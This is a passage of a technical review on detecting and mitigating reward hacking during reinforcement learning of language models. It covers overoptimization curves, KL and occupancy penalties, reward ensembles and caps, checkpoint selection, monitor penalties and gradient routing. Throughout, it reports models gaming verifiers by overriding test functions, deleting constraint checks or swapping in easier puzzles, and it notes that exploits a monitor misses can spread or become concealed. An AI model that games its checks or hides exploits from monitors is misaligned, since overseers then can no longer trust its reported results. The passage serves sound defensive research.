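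Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a different detector for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a small number of active features, then trained simple classifiers to separate a model fine-tuned on exploits from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. On models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed exploits and false alarms, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the score measures agreement with GPT-4o. The models also learned exploits from examples instead of discovering them through reinforcement learning. Unlike the shortcut direction, the detector needed examples of exploits from the start.

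Beigi and colleagues also questioned the model. At each checkpoint, they showed it the same set of programs and asked whether each was correct, whether the training tests would accept it, and how an incorrect program might pass. Two other language models scored the answers. The scores rose before exploits became common, and when a checkpoint had high scores but few exploits, later checkpoints tended to have many. But a model that can recognise an exploit won't necessarily use it. When the researchers switched the reward to the complete test suite, exploits became rare while the scores stayed high. Exploits returned quickly when the researchers restored the flawed reward, so the high scores were still a useful warning of what the model would do if the loophole reopened.

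In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) write that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works once training penalises what it flags.

| Signal | What it needs | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | A reliable auditor and about $3/q$ responses | Any exploit that the auditor can recognise | Exploits are rarer than planned for, or the sample leaves them out |
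| Held-back tests | Tests that training never uses | Programs that pass only the training tests | Both sets of tests miss the same fault |
| Panel using the rubric | Several strong graders | Credit that the verifier gives wrongly | The graders share an error, or the rubric omits something |
| Comparison without the rubric | Strong graders and the untrained model's responses | Faults that the rubric omits | The graders' own preferences decide the result |
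| Self-internalization gap | The rubric and the policy's log-probabilities | The point where progress on the rubric stops | The rubric rewards the wrong things |
| Agent that reads the log | Responses from many steps and knowledge of common exploits | Gradual changes in style or content | The exploit is of an unfamiliar kind |
| Activation detector | Access to activations, and contrasting sentences or examples | Exploits that resemble those sentences or examples | False alarms outnumber rare exploits, or training changes the policy so that the detector misses them |

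## Deciding when to stop and how far the policy may move

A designer with a trustworthy second measurement can stop training when that measurement peaks. Between audits, or without such a measurement, the designer has to limit training in advance, either by capping its length or by penalising the policy for moving away from where it started.

### The rise and fall of the true score

The standard picture of overtraining comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are networks that learn from pairs of responses which one people would prefer. Asking people was expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model played the part of the people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and PPO trained a language model against each of the smaller ones. The score from the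 small model kept climbing. The score from the large model, which counted as the truth, rose and then fell, following

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
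| 6 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 9 | 81 | 1.09 |
| 12.2 | 148 | about 0 |

Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to training time. On this curve, a run that stops at two-thirds of the time needed to reach the peak loses 6 percent of the best score, and a run that lasts twice the time needed loses 39 percent. If the designer is unsure where the peak is, stopping somewhat early is the less harmful mistake.

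Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$, so the score peaks at a larger $d$. Policy size had little effect on the peak, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The formula also predicts a large benefit from retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during policy training. One refresh halfway to $d = 9$ would raise the final score in the example from 1.09 to 3.59, assuming $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after the refresh, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

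The designer can't use this formula to predict the peak before a run, because fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires the true score. The formula also gives a smooth curve, while an exploit in code can take over within a few dozen steps.

Later work mostly confirms the shape of this curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and found that correcting for length did not remove the decline. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same trade-off in legal reasoning, where the policy switches to a different kind of output rather than simply losing ability. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, by Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), GRPO with an ordinary reward model peaked before the third pass through the data and then got worse.

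### How much movement the data can support

The most substantial revision concerns the amount of preference data, for which the 2022 experiments gave no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain in true score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}.$$

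Using a KL budget of $K$ is a bit like picking the best of $e^K$ responses. If quality follows a bell curve, the best one is about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above average. But a dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses, so it can't support picking the best of more than that. Once $K$ is well past $\ln M$, the data can't reliably guide further movement of the policy.

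The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising the budget by only about 0.7, so collecting more labels is a poor way to justify a longer run.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With clean labels, it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak score. A plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy. This matters for the size of the budget, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selecting the best of several responses does. The theorem gives an upper limit, so it explains why the true score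 stops rising but not why it falls.

### A stopping rule from geometry

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the fall for any task with finitely many states and actions. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure $\eta$, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The policy's return is $\eta \cdot R$, the sum of each frequency times its reward. The achievable occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. Every reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

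While the policy is inside the solid, training moves it straight in the direction of the training reward, and the true reward rises too if the angle between the rewards is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can only slide along it, and further training can then lower the true reward even though the reward function hasn't changed. Suppose the face runs at 70 degrees to the training reward, and the true reward lies 30 degrees from the training reward on the other side. Each unit of sliding adds $\cos 70° = 0.34$ to the training reward. The true reward is 100 degrees from the direction of travel, so it changes by $\cos 100° = -0.17$.

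The stopping rule follows from the same picture. If the designer believes that the angle is at most $\theta$, training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert,$$

where $J$ is the training return and $R$ is the part of the training reward that lies within the space of achievable policies. The left side is the reward gained per unit of movement. In the example, $\sin 30° = 0.5$ and the slide gains only 0.34, so the rule stops training at the face. Below the threshold, the direction of travel is more than $90° - \theta$ from the training reward, and some true reward within $\theta$ would be falling.

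The rule guarantees that the true reward never falls before training stops, provided that $\theta$ is an upper limit. If the gain per unit of movement shrinks steadily during training, the rule also picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case true reward. But the true reward in the example could just as well lie 30 degrees off on the same side as the face. Sliding would then raise it by $\cos 40° = 0.77$ per unit, and stopping would forgo that gain.

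Karwowski and colleagues measured this loss in 30,400 small simulated problems. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of them. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the kind and size of environment. That is a large loss when about four runs in five would have had no fall without the rule, though it was smaller when the two rewards were close.

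The rule can make an exploit permanent in the three-behaviour race, where the rewards are 0 for failure, 1 for the exploit and 1.2 for the intended behaviour. Replacing failures with exploits gains five times as much reward per unit of movement as replacing exploits with the intended behaviour. The inequality implies that the rule forbids the second replacement whenever $\theta$ is above 9 degrees. A designer less sure of the reward than this threshold allows would stop with a policy full of exploits, even though the reward ranks the three behaviours correctly.

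Applying the rule to a language model is also impractical for now. It requires estimating the occupancy measure, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results in large environments. It also requires an angle that the designer can only estimate by evaluating the true reward. A more usable, qualitative lesson is that a policy deserves an audit if it changes a lot for little extra reward.

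### What a KL penalty does to an exploit

A KL penalty works throughout the run instead of ending it. To see how much it helps, consider the policy that training would reach if it maximised $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ completely. (This $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the curve above.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

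$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The odds of an exploit against honest behaviour are therefore its odds under the reference policy multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is how much more reward the exploit gets. Suppose the exploit starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and gets 1 more unit of reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the exploit's final odds are 22 to 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the multiplier is 148, and the exploit's final share is 13 percent.

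| Starting odds of the exploit | Final share, $\beta = 0.1$ | Final share, $\beta = 0.2$ | Final share, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 96% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 1 to 100 | 99.5% | 60% | 7% |
| 1 to 10 | 99.95% | 94% | 42% |

A penalty keeps an exploit rare only if it is strong relative to the reward gap, and a fixed penalty can't always prevent a policy from concentrating on one behaviour. Because the penalty coefficient $\beta$ appears in an exponent, a designer who halves it to speed up training may get a very different policy.

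A total KL budget is no safer. A policy can go from 0.1 to 96 percent exploits with a KL divergence of only about 6.4, less than a third of the value at the peak of the curve above. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't show that the policy is free of exploits.

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards but does not rescale the penalty. If 1 percent of responses pass, that standard deviation is about 0.1, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 acts like 0.01 on the reward's original scale. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on an open language model, avoids this mismatch by subtracting the group's mean without dividing.

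The penalty also limits newly discovered correct methods just as it limits exploits. If a correct method for a hard problem starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and gets a reward 1 higher than the usual failed attempt, $\beta = 0.2$ holds its probability to 13 percent as well.

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength, so they describe the penalty's effect as "akin to early stopping". They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. In practice, using a penalty still differs from stopping early, because a run with a penalty settles near a limit, while a run without one passes through the region where the true score is highest and continues until someone stops it.

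A designer can also adjust the penalty in response to the policy's behaviour. Umer and colleagues use a reward model that scores responses on three dimensions of quality, and a monitor that tracks how much of the variation between responses falls on each. If one dimension starts to dominate, a controller raises $\beta$ and gives that dimension less weight. With the controller, performance stayed within about half a point of its peak through five passes over the data. Without it, the final win rate was 8.65 points lower with the larger reward model and 10.91 lower with the smaller one. The controller changes the weights and the penalty together, so the penalty's separate effect is unknown. A controller with a very sensitive trigger did worse than no controller, because it also held the policy back from legitimate improvements.

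### Penalising where the policy goes

The usual penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation. In a long task, small differences in action can add up to very different situations. For example, a simulated insulin pump may be trained with a reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Its policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step. Each difference looks harmless, but together they can leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

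*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore penalises differences in occupancy, which is how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. It also replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1]$, where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the frequencies under the trained policy and a base policy. The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence for behaviour that the base policy almost never shows. If the base policy uses an exploit one time in a thousand and the trained policy always uses it, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 999.

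This penalty comes with a guarantee. If the training reward and the true reward have correlation $c$ over the base policy's behaviour, then

$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{c}\Big(\text{training gain} - \sqrt{(1 - c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

with both gains in standard deviations. For $c = 0.8$, a training gain of 1 and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5. At $\chi^2 = 4$ the bound is −0.25, and the policy may be worse than the one it started from. The catch is $c$, which the designer has to estimate by measuring the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. At least that takes only one round of audits, before training.

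The table gives the true reward in four simulated environments at the best penalty strength Laidlaw and colleagues tried. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
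| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes (gridworld) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Either penalty prevents the disastrous results in the "no penalty" column. For insulin, penalising actions gave no improvement over the base policy, while penalising occupancy recovered most of the available improvement. Nearly all of that gain came from switching from actions to occupancy, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. The gridworld needed both the switch to occupancy and the switch away from KL. In the pandemic task, even the occupancy penalty recovered only about a tenth of the possible improvement, so it can prevent disaster while improving little on the base policy.

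Picking the best penalty strength requires knowing the true reward, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic. The occupancy penalty also requires training a second network to estimate how unusual each state is. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes a single response to a prompt, and in that setting the chi-squared version scored 16.94 and the KL version 16.81. The choice between the two kinds should matter more for agents that take many steps, such as coding assistants that run commands.

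### Several reward models, or a ceiling on one

Both kinds of penalty leave the reward unchanged, but with a learned reward model, a designer can also make the score itself more cautious. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. As the reward, they used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If one model gives a bad answer 3 and the other four give it 1, the average is 1.4 but the lowest score is 1, so a policy trained on the lowest score gains nothing from fooling a single model.

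They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human annotators. With a KL penalty of 0.01, both cautious scores stopped the decline in true score without making the policy notably worse. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to do the same, and the policy ended up significantly worse. In the formula for the optimum, the ensemble shrinks the reward gap, so a much weaker penalty is enough.

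This fails when all five models make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data and found that ensembles helped but left several exploits in place. In one task, the share of answers written as lists rose from roughly 8 percent in the preference data to about 50 percent after training. In another, summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these features high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning, but their models still shared these errors, and pretraining several models is expensive.

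That result is a reason to be cautious about newer methods that rely on disagreement. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) discounts rewards when value estimates or annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6 percent fewer hacking incidents in gridworlds and simulated robots. However, the annotators were synthetic, and the method assumes that the reward is most wrong where uncertainty is highest, which was not true of the lists and long summaries.

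A ceiling on the reward doesn't depend on disagreement. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the score through an S-shaped function,

$$r_{\text{capped}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}},$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Matching the reference earns 0.5 and beating it by 3 earns 0.95. Beating it by 5 earns 0.99, so the policy has little reason to chase the extreme scores where reward models are least reliable.

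Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass over the data and compared its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, correcting for length. The trained model won 70.8 percent of comparisons when it was trained with the capped reward, but only 0.1 percent with the raw reward, because that training had ruined it. Clipping the score to within one standard deviation of its mean gave a win rate of 0 percent, perhaps because that ceiling rises along with the policy's scores, whereas a fixed ceiling did help. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which they attribute to GRPO having no value network for extreme rewards to destabilise.

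Ceilings and KL penalties work well together. Since the capped reward can't exceed 1, an exploit can score at most 0.5 more than a response that matches the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$, that limits the multiplier on its odds to $e^5$, or about 148, whatever the raw score. But a ceiling doesn't help with a pass-or-fail verifier, which already gives an exploit the same reward of 1 as a correct program.

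### Choosing a checkpoint

None of these limits removes the need to decide which version of the policy to keep. A workable procedure goes like this:

1. Before training, set aside a measurement that the reward never uses, such as held-back tests or audits, and split its prompts into a selection set and a confirmation set.
2. Save the policy at regular intervals, closely enough that about ten checkpoints fall before the expected end of the run.
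3. Score every checkpoint on the same selection prompts, and audit a sample of accepted responses for exploits. With rubric rewards, the self-internalization gap is a cheap extra signal.
4. Keep training while the second measurement is rising or flat. Pause when it has been clearly below its best value, by more than about two standard errors, at two checkpoints in a row, or when audits show the hacked share growing.
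5. Take the earliest checkpoint whose score can't be distinguished from the best one, and score it once on the confirmation set.

The confirmation set matters because the highest of several noisy scores usually overstates the checkpoint's quality. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the top score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. Choosing the earliest good checkpoint loses little performance where the curve is flat, and it keeps more of the intended behaviour in the policy in case the designer later has to correct the reward and resume training.

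Requiring two bad checkpoints before stopping protects against reacting to noise. That would be too slow for an exploit that becomes dominant in 25 steps, so training runs on code need closely spaced checkpoints and an alarm based on audits. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the training reward levels off, which worked with their capped reward. It's a poor general rule because the reward also levels off when a policy is trapped, and can keep rising long after quality has peaked.

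### When to keep training

All these safeguards hinder learning if the verifier is sound, meaning that it accepts only responses that do the task. There is then no exploit to prevent, and a KL penalty mainly slows the spread of rare correct methods. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that in some domains, such as mathematics, a weak KL penalty or none can improve performance. Early stopping can also end training before the policy learns the intended behaviour. Most of the simulated runs with an imperfect reward never declined, and Cassie would never have walked if training had stopped while it was still stepping in place.

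If the second measurement keeps rising with the training reward, a designer can reasonably lower the penalty and extend the run, even through a long plateau, as long as audits keep finding few exploits. A task being mathematical isn't enough to justify this, since its checker may look at only part of the answer, like the one that read just the last two digits. A verifier can also be sound for everything the policy has produced so far and fail on what it produces next, as the ordinary verifier did in the train puzzles, so audits have to continue for as long as training does.

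## Changing the training signal while exploits are still possible

When audits show that a verifier accepts exploits, the obvious response is to fix the verifier or remove the tasks where it fails. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to do both after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Often the designer suspects more loopholes than anyone has found. Training then has to continue with a verifier that still rewards exploits, and the designer can only change how the policy learns from those rewards. Most methods rely on a monitor, an automatic check, separate from the verifier, that flags likely exploits.

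### Dropping flagged rollouts or penalising them

The designer can drop a flagged rollout from the update (screening) or keep it and subtract a penalty from its reward. A benchmark published on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 compares the two. It trains Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The environment checks each program by calling a test function, which the program can replace by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt mentions the function's name but not the loophole.

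Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09 percent of responses. Without intervention, it found the loophole within 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training 79 percent of its responses to held-out problems were exploits. Another 14 percent were correct programs that also replaced the tests.

The researchers ran each intervention with three random seeds and several monitors:

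| Monitor | Flagged rollouts penalised | Flagged rollouts dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | About 0% exploits | 0.9% exploits |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0% exploits | Exploits took over in one run of three |
| Language-model judge | No run above 20% exploits | Exploits took over in two runs of three |

Some exploits remained even though a perfect monitor dropped every exploit from the training data. The researchers attribute this to correct programs that also replaced the tests. These programs weren't exploits, so they stayed in the data, and the policy kept learning to replace tests.

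A simpler reason would also apply even without those programs. Dropping rollouts that use an exploit removes the exploit's reward but doesn't penalise it. Suppose a policy fails on a hard problem 97 percent of the time, solves it 2 percent of the time and uses an exploit 1 percent of the time, with a separate logit for each behaviour. If the advantages of the remaining rollouts sum to zero, the logit for solving rises by as much as the logit for failing drops, and the exploit's logit doesn't change. Once the first two logits have each moved by 2, the policy solves the problem 51 percent of the time and uses the exploit 3.5 percent of the time, even though no exploit contributed to an update. Exploits become rarer again only as correct solutions take over, so dropping should work worst on hard problems.

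Filtering has a similar weakness in supervised fine-tuning. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that removing examples of an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. For two traits of a Gemini model, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the responses with another model's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. Although supervised fine-tuning differs from reinforcement learning, in both cases training on the data left after filtering can still produce the behaviour.

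### How large the penalty has to be

Penalties fail in a different way, which the designer can predict with arithmetic. In the benchmark, a response earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty cancelled the 3. In one run the monitor was right 90 percent of the time. A caught exploit earned 0.5 and a missed one earned 3.5, so exploits earned $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$ on average. This was still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that failed the tests, and exploits came to dominate that run. The average exploit rate across the three runs with this monitor was 15 percent.

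Ignoring false alarms, if the monitor catches a fraction $s$ of exploits, a penalty $P$ makes exploits worth less than failure only if

$$P > \frac{3}{s}.$$

At $s = 0.9$ the penalty must exceed 3.33, and the researchers suggest 4. At $s = 0.5$ it must exceed 6. Comparing exploits with correct programs, which earn 3.5, would give a lower threshold, but it's the wrong comparison for a policy that can rarely write a correct program.

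A larger penalty also does more damage when the monitor is wrong. If the monitor flags a fraction $f$ of correct programs, their average reward falls by $fP$. GRPO spreads the penalty over every token in the response, so the policy also learns to avoid any good code in the flagged program. The language-model judge caught 85 to 95 percent of exploits, but its overall accuracy during training was only about 50 percent, and both penalising and dropping the programs it flagged noticeably reduced what the model learned about coding. Averaged over the monitors and adjusted for accuracy, the loss in coding performance was 2.3 points smaller with dropping than with penalising (95 percent interval 0.3 to 4.3).

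With perfect labels, both methods produced models that programmed better than models trained with no loophole. The researchers don't know why. They suggest, among other explanations, that models waste effort on something like test replacement even when it can't succeed.

In most runs, the exploit rate either stayed near zero or rose to between 40 and 60 percent, so an average of 15 percent does not describe any of the three runs it covers. The rate exceeded 20 percent in four runs that dropped rollouts and one that penalised them. Those counts are small enough for chance to matter, and a designer who tried only one seed could easily have picked the wrong method. The case for penalties is stronger than the counts suggest, because a clear mechanism also supports it.

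### Scaling the penalty by an internal score

A monitor doesn't have to give a yes-or-no verdict. Advantage Modification, the method that Wu and Tang propose in *From Rebound to Remedy*, uses the shortcut direction described earlier, which they found from sentences about taking shortcuts and not from examples of exploits. For each response $i$ in a group, it works like this:

1. Project the model's activations onto the direction to get a score $s_i$.
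2. Compare the score with the rest of the group: $z_i = (s_i - \bar s)/\max(\sigma_s, 0.1)$. The floor of 0.1 stops tiny differences from producing large values.
3. If $z_i$ is positive, reduce the reward. The additive version uses $r_i' = r_i - \alpha z_i$, and the multiplicative version uses $r_i' = r_i\,(1 - \alpha\,\text{sigmoid}(z_i))$. If $z_i$ is zero or negative, leave the reward alone.
4. Compute GRPO's advantages from the changed rewards.

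(The paper says that the activations come from the last token of the prompt. All responses in a group share a prompt, so that would give them identical scores. The activations presumably come from the response.)

The penalty applies only to above-average scores because a two-sided rule would also reward below-average ones. A failed program could then earn reward for not looking like an exploit, and training would encourage the policy to lower its score instead of solving the problem.

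The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because GRPO measures every response against the group. Take a group with 12 exploits, one correct program and three failures that compile. Passing responses earn 3.5 and the failures 0.5. Suppose the scores separate the exploits cleanly from everything else, and use the multiplicative version with $\alpha = 2$:

| Response | Advantage with no penalty | Penalty after normalising | Penalty before normalising |
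|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | +0.48 | −0.13 | −0.48 |
| Correct program | +0.48 | +0.48 | +3.37 |
| Failure | −2.08 | −2.08 | +0.79 |

Applying the penalty after the average is calculated slightly discourages the exploits, but the correct program is still compared with an average that they have inflated. Applying it first lowers that average, so the one correct program gets seven times as much reinforcement. An unwanted side effect is that the failures also get a positive advantage.

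The choice of formula matters a lot too. This is what an exploit earns after the penalty, again assuming clean separation, when a failure that compiles earns 0.5:

| Exploits' share of the group | Additive, $\alpha = 2$ | Multiplicative, $\alpha = 1$ | Multiplicative, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.50 | 0.17 | −3.17 |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.53 | −2.45 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| 90% | 2.83 | 1.46 | −0.58 |

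As exploits become more common, they pull the group's average score closer to their own, so the penalty on each one shrinks. The additive penalty makes an exploit worth less than a failure only while exploits are under about 31 percent of the group. The multiplicative version at $\alpha = 2$ never leaves an above-average response with a positive reward. That probably explains why raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's exploit rate from 84.0 to 24.9 percent, and why raising it further made little difference.

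Wu and Tang compared both versions with a penalty from a language-model judge and with suppression, which removes the shortcut direction from the activations while the model generates responses. They measured exploits with the loophole open and coding ability with it closed:

| Method | Phi-4-mini: exploits | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: exploits | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
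| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppression | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Trained without the loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The judge outperformed the additive version, which suggests that the size of the penalty mattered at least as much as the quality of the score. On Qwen3-4B, the multiplicative version cut exploits from 79.0 to 18.1 percent. The LessWrong benchmark used the same model and nearly the same loophole, also started from 79 percent, and reached zero by penalising whatever its activation classifier flagged. But that classifier was trained on exploits written by models that had already been trained to hack. Advantage Modification needs no such examples, so it can be used against a loophole that nobody has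 seen yet, though it left roughly one response in five an exploit.

With $\alpha = 2$, the formula as printed also removes the entire reward from any honest response that scores above its group's average. In a group without exploits, about half of the correct programs lose their reward. This seems to do little damage in practice. When Wu and Tang trained without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0 percent of problems with the method and 15.2 percent without it, presumably because the score had little to do with correctness and the lost rewards were just noise. A group made up only of exploits is a bigger problem, because exploits that score below the average keep their full reward, so the method has to start before exploits take over.

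### Exploits that the monitor can't see

The condition $P > 3/s$ assumes that the monitor catches every kind of exploit some of the time. If it never catches a particular kind, $s$ is zero for that kind and no penalty is large enough. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* by training Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each once. The model returns both a solution and the function that tests it, so it can exploit the task by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every exploit of the first kind and none of the others.

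Fine-tuning before the experiment had given the model a 4.7 percent exploit rate, spread across all three kinds of exploit. With no intervention, reinforcement learning made trivial tests the most common behaviour. With a penalty, the final policy deleted the constraint check in about 26 percent of responses but never used a trivial test, so the monitor would have shown an exploit rate of zero. Changing the size of the penalty made no real difference, as the formula predicts.

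This is consistent with the LessWrong benchmark, where penalties did well, because all the exploits there used a single loophole and the monitors' errors were mostly about individual responses. The most important number for a designer is recall on the worst-covered kind of exploit, which overall accuracy can hide completely. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in the Anthropic alignment blog post *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, that training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal its exploits.

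Their alternative, gradient routing, uses the monitor to decide which parameters learn from a rollout and leaves the reward as it is:

1. Freeze the original model and add two small sets of new neurons to every layer, the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. Sample rollouts with both adapters switched on, and score them with the ordinary, flawed verifier.
3. If the monitor doesn't flag a rollout, use it to update both adapters. If the monitor flags it, update only the forget adapter, with the gradient doubled.
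4. In parallel, switch off the forget adapter and train the retain adapter on a similar task with no known loophole, which Ward and colleagues call an anchor. This keeps the model working in the form that people will use.
5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

The one change GRPO needs is to use the average reward of the group's unflagged rollouts as the baseline for each advantage, so that the advantages reaching the retain adapter sum to zero.

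During training the policy cheated by using trivial tests in up to 38 percent of responses. Deleting the forget adapter brought the rate of exploits of all kinds close to zero. On a version of the puzzles with no loopholes, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more than before training, which matched the best of the other methods. Updating both adapters on everything and then deleting one left exploits at about 22 percent, so most of the reduction came from the routing.

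It's surprising that the two unmonitored exploits never spread, because nothing penalised them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the policy learned the detected exploit first. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 uses an undetected exploit and the others fail. Its advantage is 3.9. If six of the others use trivial tests, the detected exploit, their rewards widen the group's spread and the first rollout's advantage drops to 1.8. The six flagged rollouts each have that same advantage, with a doubled gradient. The policy therefore learns the detected exploit, in parameters the designer will delete, and has little pressure to find another. A penalty on the detected exploit has the opposite effect, because it stops that exploit from competing with those the monitor misses.

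That explanation can't be complete, because in some of the six toy tasks that Ward and colleagues gave a 135-million-parameter model, undetected exploits appeared throughout training and deleting the forget adapter still suppressed them. The forget adapter may have learned something general about cheating, so that updates on undetected exploits mostly strengthened it rather than the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for this as weak.

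The researchers also tried a version of gradient routing for supervised fine-tuning on a much larger model, Qwen3-32B. Half of the training examples were recordings of agents cheating on coding tasks, and only a fifth of those were labelled as cheating. They then tested the trained models on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to cheat. The model trained with gradient routing cheated on none of the tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 percent, the same as the untrained model. Zero in 99 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Without the prompt, most methods produced models that cheated on less than 5 percent of tasks, and gradient routing had no clear advantage. Each method had one training run.

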